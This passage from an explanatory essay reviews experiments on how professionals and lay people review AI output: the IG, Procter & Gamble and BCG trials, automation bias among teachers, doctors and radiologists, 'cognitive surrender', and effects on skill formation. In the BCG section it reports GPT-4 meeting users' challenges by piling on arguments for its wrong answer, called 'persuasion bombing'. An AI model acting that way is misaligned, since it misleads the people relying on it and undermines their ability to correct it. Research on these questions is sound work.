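Virk and Liu suspected that people might overlook the AI's decisions because they are hidden in paragraphs, or accept them because they can't imagine any others. To test this, they ran a second survey with 18 people. Each person read four analyses with the method set out in separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for every step, such as a different way to measure the model's error. Nine people saw each version of each task. Eight of the nine who saw only the steps noticed the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

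Setting out the steps probably helped because it made the choice of price visible to readers. The alternatives then added a lot of technical text, which some participants found hard to use. With so few participants, a gap as large as the one between five in ten and eight in nine would turn up about one time in seven even if layout made no difference. The AI had also written new analyses for the second survey, so the wording changed along with the layout. On four of the other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though mostly not the ones the alternatives pointed to. The result justifies testing clearer layouts on more people.

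Virk and Liu's participants did poorly at a task on which the BCG consultants with ChatGPT did well. The BCG comparison group, which had no AI, also missed many errors, so people who could not question a model did poorly in both experiments. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show why ChatGPT helped. For example, most of the BCG consultants had a postgraduate degree, and more than a quarter wrote code at work.

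### The wall at IG

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked employees of IG, a British online trading company, to do the job of its web analysts, who write articles about investing for the company's website. Of the 78 participants, 12 were web analysts, 26 were marketing specialists and 40 were technology specialists such as data scientists and software developers. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use an AI tool made for IG and others to work without AI.

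*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) gives the average grades of the people who used AI, on a five-point scale that IG's head of research supplied.

| Group | Outline | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

Without AI, the web analysts made much better outlines than the other groups, but with it all three groups did about equally well. The marketing specialists also matched the web analysts at writing, while the technology specialists fell about 13% short.

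Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, attribute the difference to the nature of the two jobs. An outline follows a template of headings, keywords and main points, and even a beginner can tell whether the AI's suggestions are reasonable. An article requires many small judgments about tone, emphasis and what will interest a reader. Bojinov took part in the IG study, and Candelon co-wrote the BCG paper.

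Interviews after the experiment showed that the technology specialists treated the AI's draft articles as technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They removed marketing language because it looked like padding, cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted the lines that invite a reader to act. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The drafts had not needed any of these changes. The marketing specialists worked from the same drafts but could tell which parts to keep.

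The published accounts don't give a grade for an unedited AI draft, so they don't show how much damage the editing did. Only 12 web analysts took part, and some of them worked without AI, so the specialists' averages come from a handful of people. With so few, a modest difference between outsiders and specialists would be easy to miss. The grades measure how well an article fits IG's standards, and nobody tested whether customers preferred the longer, more promotional articles that the data scientists disliked.

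AI also made everyone much faster. Outlining took 23 minutes on average instead of 63, and writing took 22 instead of 87. On speed alone, a company would have little reason to stop data scientists from writing for its website. Candelon and Bojinov advise companies to let mixed groups plan the work but leave the finished product to people who know the field. One experiment with a 2024 tool is limited evidence for that advice, and they expect the wall to move as AI improves. They connect the wall with the "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. The term comes from an earlier trial, which Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits.

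### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, found a much more hopeful result among 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a maker of consumer goods. Between May and July 2024, the participants each spent a day developing proposals for real needs in their own parts of the business. They worked in either research and development or commercial jobs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or paired with someone from the other group, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

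People who worked alone with AI scored about 10% higher than people who worked alone without it, and did at least as well as pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a similar mix of the two.

The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in June 2026, reports separate results for employees who seldom develop products. Those who worked alone with AI gained 0.32 standard deviations in quality, while those who worked with a human partner but no AI gained almost nothing (0.02). One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. This is the best evidence so far that AI can stand in for some of the experience a person lacks.

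But a product proposal resembles IG's outlines more than its articles. It has no single right answer, and a technical mistake in it may go unnoticed until somebody tries to make the product. The judges could say whether an idea looked feasible, but the trial did not test whether a commercial manager would notice a chemistry mistake by the AI. Many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences almost unchanged, so they would have passed on any such mistakes.

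In the Procter & Gamble experiment, each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and about 20% for random choice. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. They were also less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top 10%. The BCG consultants became too confident in the model, while Procter & Gamble's staff doubted the work they had done with it, so using AI doesn't make people more confident about everything.

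Procter & Gamble made gifts to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and one author had been a paid consultant to the company before the study.

### Stronger models and the same grades

All these experiments used models available in 2024, so they don't show what stronger models would change. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) offers a way to separate the person's contribution from the model's. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 LLMs of different sizes and release dates, or no AI. They did tasks from their own fields, so the trial is only indirect evidence about non-specialists. Experienced people from the same profession graded the work out of seven, and a grade of five or more raised the pay from $15 to $30.

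On tasks that involved analysis and writing but no outside tools, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also collected the models' own answers to these tasks, and their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The grades of people using AI stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and people using them did better than that. The strongest models scored above five alone, and people with access to them handed in worse work than the models produced by themselves.

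Although grades are not error rates, the trial suggests that professionals using strong models can pass the break-even point of review, even in their own fields and with money at stake.

Merali's study doesn't show how this happened. It compared the average grade of the models' answers with the average grade of the people's work, but didn't track individual drafts. Some participants may have edited a good answer into a worse one, as IG's data scientists did. Others may have asked the model for only part of the task, or described it badly, and never seen a good answer. There is also little evidence for each model, because only 167 people did these tasks with AI, or about 13 per model. Quality did rise with newer models when Merali sorted the results by release date instead of computing power. However, that comparison uses people without AI as the starting point, so some of the rise comes from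 having any AI.

It can still be worth changing what strong models produce. Merali's tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and the instructions contained most of the information needed. People have more to add on longer work, such as Epoch AI's tasks, where even the best models fell short, and when the model hasn't been given all the facts, as with the retailer missing from the sales records.

People did work faster with better models, taking about 8% less time for each year of model progress. If the quality of the finished work stays the same while the time falls, a company will gain, but much less than the improvement in the models would allow.

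### Knowing what a correct result looks like

Non-specialists did well at outlining articles, proposing products and writing the steps of a data-cleaning program, but badly at finishing an article in an unfamiliar style, building a predictive model and spotting flaws in an analysis without help. This may be because people succeed when they already know what a correct result looks like and lack only the skill to produce it.

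In an interview reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Olga Pirog, who used to lead IG's work on data and AI, said the marketing specialists succeeded because they "knew what good content looked like", although they had not written it themselves. The BCG results fit this explanation. Consultants already clean data in spreadsheets, so in the coding task ChatGPT only had to turn familiar steps into Python. In the prediction task they had to decide what it means for a football match to be predictable, and ChatGPT closed less than half of the gap. Consultants who had never coded gained about nine points on that task, which could be chance, while competent coders gained 27.

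GPT-4's strengths could explain the BCG pattern just as well. It may have been better at short programs than at open-ended modelling, and an experiment with one model can't separate the two explanations. The IG experiment separates them better, because the marketing and technology specialists had the same tool and the same job but got different results. But researchers can't assign occupations at random, so the data scientists may have been weaker writers from the start or may have cared less about a marketing article.

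Virk and Liu's findings fit this explanation less well. Their marketers knew that holidays affect sales but didn't object when a statistical analysis left holidays out. So knowing what a good result looks like may help only when the fault is visible in the result. A marketing specialist can tell that an article is too dry by reading it, but a list of five customers looks the same whether it is right or wrong. That may be why so few of the BCG consultants got the list right, even though the task told them exactly what to produce.

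The explanation suggests a check that the manager at the furniture company could do. She can't tell from a prediction of 12% growth that the model has counted some orders twice. But the same code must have produced a sales total for last year, and she can compare that with the figure in the company's accounts, which she already knows. She needs no statistics to do this, but she does need a reason to look for the total.

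IG could test the explanation directly at little cost. It could give half of its data scientists the scoring chart and some of the web analysts' best articles before they edited the AI's draft, and give the other half only the draft. If the first group's grades rose to the marketing specialists' level, that would mean the data scientists had lacked a clear picture of the goal, which a company can supply in an hour. If not, it would mean the specialists' advantage comes from years of practice, which no AI tool or checklist will quickly replace.

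## Experiments on whether reviewers notice AI errors

IG's marketing specialists edited AI drafts well because they already knew what a good article looked like. Professionals checking AI output in their own field should always have this kind of knowledge, and most human oversight relies on it. Researchers have tested how well this knowledge helps them catch errors by giving consultants, teachers and doctors AI output that the researchers knew was wrong.

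### A case built to defeat GPT-4

The best-known test is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a trial published in 2026 that involved 758 BCG consultants and the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. About half invented a new shoe and planned its launch, and those with GPT-4 did this work faster and about 30% better than those without it. The other 373 worked on a business case that the researchers and BCG had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

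In one experiment, consultants advised a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. A consultant who pasted all the material into GPT-4 would get a recommendation for the wrong brand.

Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and only 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short course on how to prompt it. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the trained consultants also spent the least time on the case. People without AI took 38 minutes on average, the untrained group took about seven minutes less, and the trained group took more than 11 minutes less. The course may have led people to hand over more of the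 work. Carelessness about the result is a less likely explanation, because BCG linked performance in the trial to recognition that counts towards annual bonuses.

Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right, either by overruling the model or by working out the answer themselves. The trial had only one case of this kind, which the researchers adjusted through several rounds of testing until GPT-4 failed it. The result therefore shows how much a model can mislead good professionals on a task just beyond its ability, but not how often they meet such a task.

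The researchers also asked other BCG consultants and a group of business students to score how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. These graders did not know which brand was right. On a ten-point scale, recommendations written without AI averaged 5.9, those written with GPT-4 averaged 6.9, and those from the trained group averaged 7.3. Wrong recommendations also scored higher when written with AI. They averaged about 7, compared with about 6 for right recommendations written without it.

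Among the recommendations written without AI, the right ones scored 0.6 points higher than the wrong ones, so a muddled memo was a modest reason to check the analysis. GPT-4 improved the writing whether or not the analysis was sound, which makes muddled writing a less useful warning. The mistake in this case also came from what the consultant had missed in the interviews, so a reader with only the finished memo could not have seen it.

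A consultant who becomes suspicious can question the model, but its reply may make matters worse. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studied 72 BCG consultants who challenged GPT-4's answers by checking facts, pointing out flaws or disagreeing. GPT-4 often replied with more data and arguments for its original answer, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". These conversations show that asking a model to defend its work is a poor substitute for going back to the interviews, though they can't show how many consultants would have got the answer right if GPT-4 had corrected itself.

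### Wrong grades and wrong diagnoses

The brand case was hard, so some consultants may have been unable to see the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed that difficulty. They gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, a list stating which of its five answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a colleague or to an AI system. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

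When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from AI. That is a difference of 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%. Both differences are small compared with the error that remained under either label. The proposed grade was three points off, and the teachers' grades were still about half as far from the fair one, even though they had a list that made the fair grade easy to work out.

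When the proposed grade was too generous, the teachers ended up 1.94 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.82 if they thought AI had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label mattered for only one kind of error, so the headline of Monash University's press release on the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is broader than the result. Teachers also left larger errors in place when the grade was too generous, whoever they thought had proposed it, perhaps because few of them like to give a student a grade as low as 2 out of 10.

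Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. Teachers who rated the AI as more able left more of the harsh grade in place. But teachers gave these ratings after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, so the explanation is tentative. The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences from other teachers are uncertain.

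Trials with doctors have used real AI models with planted errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

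The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. The trial had no group without ChatGPT and no untrained group, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none or whether the 20 hours of training helped.

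Experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were only categories, so an error can mislead professionals even without a fluent explanation.

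In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors answered questions about rare blood diseases, saw a model's response and answered again. When the response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect. This evidence is weak because the true effect could be more than a hundred times larger than estimated or several times smaller, and because "stayed the same" includes doctors who sensibly ignored the bad response.

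### Taking a chatbot's answer

The professionals in these trials made judgments that experts can argue about. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with one right answer and a tempting wrong one. Having a single right answer makes the effect of AI advice easier to measure. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

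In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, while the others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Without telling participants, Shaw and Nave randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was right and 31% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

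Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for one step of one's own reasoning. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, they count as surrender 73% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer.

That count is probably too high. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already believed the ball cost ten cents and asked the chatbot to make sure did not surrender their judgment to it. The fall from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm.

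### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Sometimes a reviewer should say that they can't judge, as the furniture company's analyst did by refusing to sign. People may be less likely to say this when they can see an AI's answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

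In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prepared AI answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In a later experiment, people with AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was higher, at 76 compared with 30.

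With no penalty for declining a question or guessing wrong, people given a plausible answer had little reason not to use it. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore also ran versions in which a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one lost ten cents. In one of these, people with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it.

Whether people ask for the AI's answer seems to matter little. Shaw argued in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that researchers should let participants choose whether to consult a live model, because displaying an AI answer is a different situation. Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the answer automatically in their last experiment, and people without money at stake declined 1% of the questions instead of 35%. The result was similar in their earlier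 experiments, in which people had to ask. This matters at work because search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers that nobody requested.

### Pay, effort and attitudes to AI

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would help people catch a chatbot's errors. In it, 238 people earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without pay or feedback, and they also rejected fewer of its right answers.

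But the reward made people better at the puzzles in general. Accuracy rose from 42% to 64% on the one puzzle each person solved without the chatbot, and from 31% to 46% when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice therefore still reduced accuracy by about 19 percentage points in the rewarded group, compared with 12 in the other group. These gaps are rough because they rest on a single unaided puzzle per person, but they don't suggest that the reward made bad advice less harmful. The design also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may matter more, because it showed people immediately that the chatbot had misled them, which reviewers at work seldom find out.

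Money had a modest effect in the film quiz too. With ten cents at stake on each question, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested bonuses on a task much closer to office work. Their 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, but participants made fewer corrections and accepted more errors when they had to supply the correct figure each time they flagged a wrong one.

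That finding matters because many workplaces unintentionally impose the same rule. An employee who notices that a forecast counts orders twice usually has to rebuild it, and can avoid that work by approving it. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study had much less work to avoid, since correcting an emissions figure takes a moment.

Time pressure also made the chatbot's errors harder to resist, though it made the chatbot more useful when its advice was right. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice got 12% of answers right when its advice was wrong, compared with 20% for people with no time limit. When its advice was right, the hurried users got 71% right, compared with 33% for people who worked without it under the same time limit.

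People who distrust AI tend to be better at reviewing its work. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI a week before the task and found that they predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographics. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, and in some analyses those who enjoy effortful thinking, were better at resisting those answers.

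The Greek teachers seem to be an exception. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that they rated AI as less fair, competent and accountable than a colleague but deferred to its harsh grades anyway. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said. The two findings can both be true, because teachers who thought less of the AI corrected its harsh grades more than other teachers did, but even a sceptical group corrected too little on average. Nobody assigned these attitudes at random, and sceptics may simply be more careful people, so a company might not improve its reviewers by making them more suspicious.

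### How much wrong advice the experiments contain

The obvious reply to all this is that real AI tools are wrong far less often than the ones in these experiments.

| Who checked | What they checked | Share of AI answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BCG consultants | One business case | Chosen because GPT-4 failed it |
| Greek teachers | One grade | All |
| Doctors in Pakistan, group with errors | Six diagnoses | Half |
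| Radiologists | 50 mammogram ratings | About a quarter |
| Shaw and Nave's participants | Puzzles | About half |
| Film quiz participants | Six questions | Almost all |

Following a system that is usually right is sensible, so an experiment in which it is usually wrong penalizes people for a good habit. The researchers accept much of this. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the AI is better than the person. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, so they chose questions the model couldn't answer. With a reliable model, nobody could tell excessive deference from good judgment.

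Shaw and Nave's own figures support the reply. People scored 71% with right advice, 31% with wrong advice and 46% alone. If they kept using the chatbot the same way, it would raise their accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36% of the time. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did slightly better overall than people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

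The reply defends the person who uses AI to answer a question, but not the organisation that relies on that person as a check. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones. If we use these as the detection and false alarm rates in the review formula, such a reviewer would improve the AI's work only if more than about a quarter of it were wrong. With pay and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16%. Both calculations favour the reviewers, because they assume that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. A good model's error rate is below both thresholds, so people who behaved like this would not improve its answers and would probably make them slightly worse.

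The high share of wrong answers probably also makes reviewers look better at noticing errors than they are. Participants had reasons to become suspicious, especially those who were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The prevalence effect would lead people to notice a larger share of errors than they would if errors were rare. So these experiments probably exaggerate how much people harm themselves by relying on AI, but understate how likely they are to miss any given error.

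Conditions at work differ in other ways that could help reviewers. A doctor with a real patient can order another test, and a teacher who gives an unfair grade may have to explain it to a parent. The Greek teachers earned only a 50-cent donation to charity for completing the survey. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real grading might make teachers rely on AI more or think harder for themselves, and their experiment can't show which.

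### Whether newer models change the result

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is far behind the models of December 2026, which could well solve the brand case, so the 60% and 71% from that trial are not a forecast of how consultants would do on the same task with a current model. The persuasion bombing was also GPT-4's behaviour, and a newer model might admit mistakes more readily or argue for them more skilfully.

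The objection applies less to the other experiments, because researchers supplied the errors. The experiments with Greek teachers and Dratsch's radiologists used no AI, and the doctors in Pakistan saw mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The subtler errors of newer models may be even harder to notice than an obvious mistake like a grade of 5 beside a list showing four right answers out of five.

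One trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a more recent model, ChatGPT-5.1. In it, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with the model's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Doctors who also saw a cue about how far to trust each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, so the doctors without the cue were missing things they could have caught. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial doesn't measure how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes errors on its own.

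Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models often answered correctly where Step 3.5 Flash had failed, but all three got the hardest question wrong. Although better models give people fewer wrong answers to accept, none of these experiments gives a reason to expect that people will get better at rejecting the ones that remain.

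### Ignoring advice that is right

Under-reliance on AI is also common among professionals. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the doctors had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

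The scores don't show whether the doctors saw GPT-4's better answers and rejected them, or never saw them because they asked the wrong questions. The same uncertainty applies to Merali's consultants, whose work stayed at the same grade however strong their model was.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but extra information about the context of a case did. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement from the predictions to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, even though two opinions drawn from the same scan tend to share errors.

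In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) again found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. But the same people also made less effort when the AI was confident, so someone who relies on AI too little can still check its work too little.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment also shows both failures. When the chatbot was right, people with access to it solved only 71% of the puzzles, mainly because they didn't consult it on almost half of them. When it was wrong, those who consulted it accepted four in five of its answers. Telling these people to trust the chatbot less would have prevented some errors but also lost them many right answers, and telling them to trust it more would have had the opposite effect. They lacked a way to tell its good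 answers from its bad ones. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude from the radiologists' results that, unless people can correct such mistakes, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

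## Experiments and practice data on how AI use affects skill

Experience partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment against wrong suggestions, and people mostly gain experience by doing the work. The furniture company's analyst looks for repeated order numbers because they have built forecasts from order files, but someone who has only approved forecasts may not know to look. If AI does the work that used to teach people, fewer of them may be able to check its output.

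AI could affect skill in three ways, which call for different evidence. An analyst with ten years' experience may lose the ability to make forecasts. To detect this, researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after they start using it. A trainee who starts work this year may never gain the ability, which researchers can study by comparing beginners who learn with and without AI. Both may also need abilities that the old job didn't require, such as telling a model what it can't see in the file. People who differ in such an ability should gain different amounts from the same AI when they know equally little about the subject.

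### Learning a programming tool with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks on request.

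Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, read it and understand the ideas behind it, which are the abilities needed to check AI-written code. It did not test writing code. According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, people who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the assistant made no difference. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

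The gap was widest on finding errors. People without the assistant made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the assistant's users by how they worked.

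| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
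| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without an assistant. People who had the assistant find and fix their errors, the part of the work that teaches debugging, scored lowest. But the groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able from the start.

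Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz minutes after the tasks, paid participants a flat fee and encouraged them to work as fast as they could. A developer who had to maintain the same program for a year would have more reason to understand it. On the other hand, developers increasingly use agents that write whole programs, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from those, because writing a question for a chat assistant at least makes them think about the problem. The model's age matters little here, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks.

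### Students after weeks and years

BCG's consultants, who remembered no more after using ChatGPT than after searching the web, also took their test straight away. Experiments with a longer delay suggest that the gap doesn't close by itself. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The review also covers trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people. AI help improved people's immediate results, but they did worse afterwards without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

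People in Liu's trials also chose what kind of help to ask for. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues varied the assistant instead. High-school students who practised maths with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher practice grades, but their grades on an exam without AI were 17% lower than those of students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. This is the best evidence that the kind of help matters, regardless of who asks for it.

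Something similar may be happening outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell 27% relative to graph problems.

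In supervised tests without AI, the odds that students answered a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70% of word problems right would get about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI. However, Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used it. The supervised result also comes from only 6,698 answers, so the true fall in the odds could be between 2% and 44%.

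### Programmers in contests that ban AI

Yao's own study concerns people with much stronger reasons to learn. It covers 2018 to 2025 and follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve puzzles and compete for a rating. Users can easily get help from AI, since the site didn't ban it from contests until 2024 and can't enforce the ban. Some of them also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Those finals are supervised and contestants can't use AI.

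Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from how people practised. A programmer working alone often submits a solution, sees it fail, fixes it and tries again. Someone who pastes in AI-written code is more likely to succeed the first time. Yao therefore built one measure of AI-like practice from the share of problems solved at the first attempt, the number of attempts per solved problem and the number of quick retries after a failure.

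Among 5,283 users who had not reached either contest's finals, those whose practice was more AI-like improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of AI-like practice was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among 1,407 finalists there was no clear link. Yao also looked at university finalists who had entered the Codeforces contests after the 2021 release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool. Those whose practice had become more AI-like were on teams that solved slightly more problems in the finals, about 0.16 more per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8.

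Yao's explanation is that some people practise with AI and others let it do their practice for them. The two groups' work looks the same while they have AI, but the contests' qualifying rounds ban it, which removes most of the people who depend on it. The finalists are those for whom AI made practice more useful.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The result for recent university finalists comes from 67 people, and each score is for a team of three. Programmers' habits were already changing before ChatGPT, and they changed most on fairly hard problems, although AI should have helped most with easy ones. Someone who tested their code more carefully before submitting it would also look like an AI user. When Yao included less active users, finalists with more AI-like practice improved more slowly too. Yao accepts that the data don't prove AI damaged anyone's skill.

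An employer can still use the distinction. If the furniture company's trainee and its analyst both hand in good forecasts made with AI, the company can't tell from the forecasts which of them could spot an order counted twice. To find out, it would have to ask each of them to check a faulty file without AI.

### Doctors working without AI again

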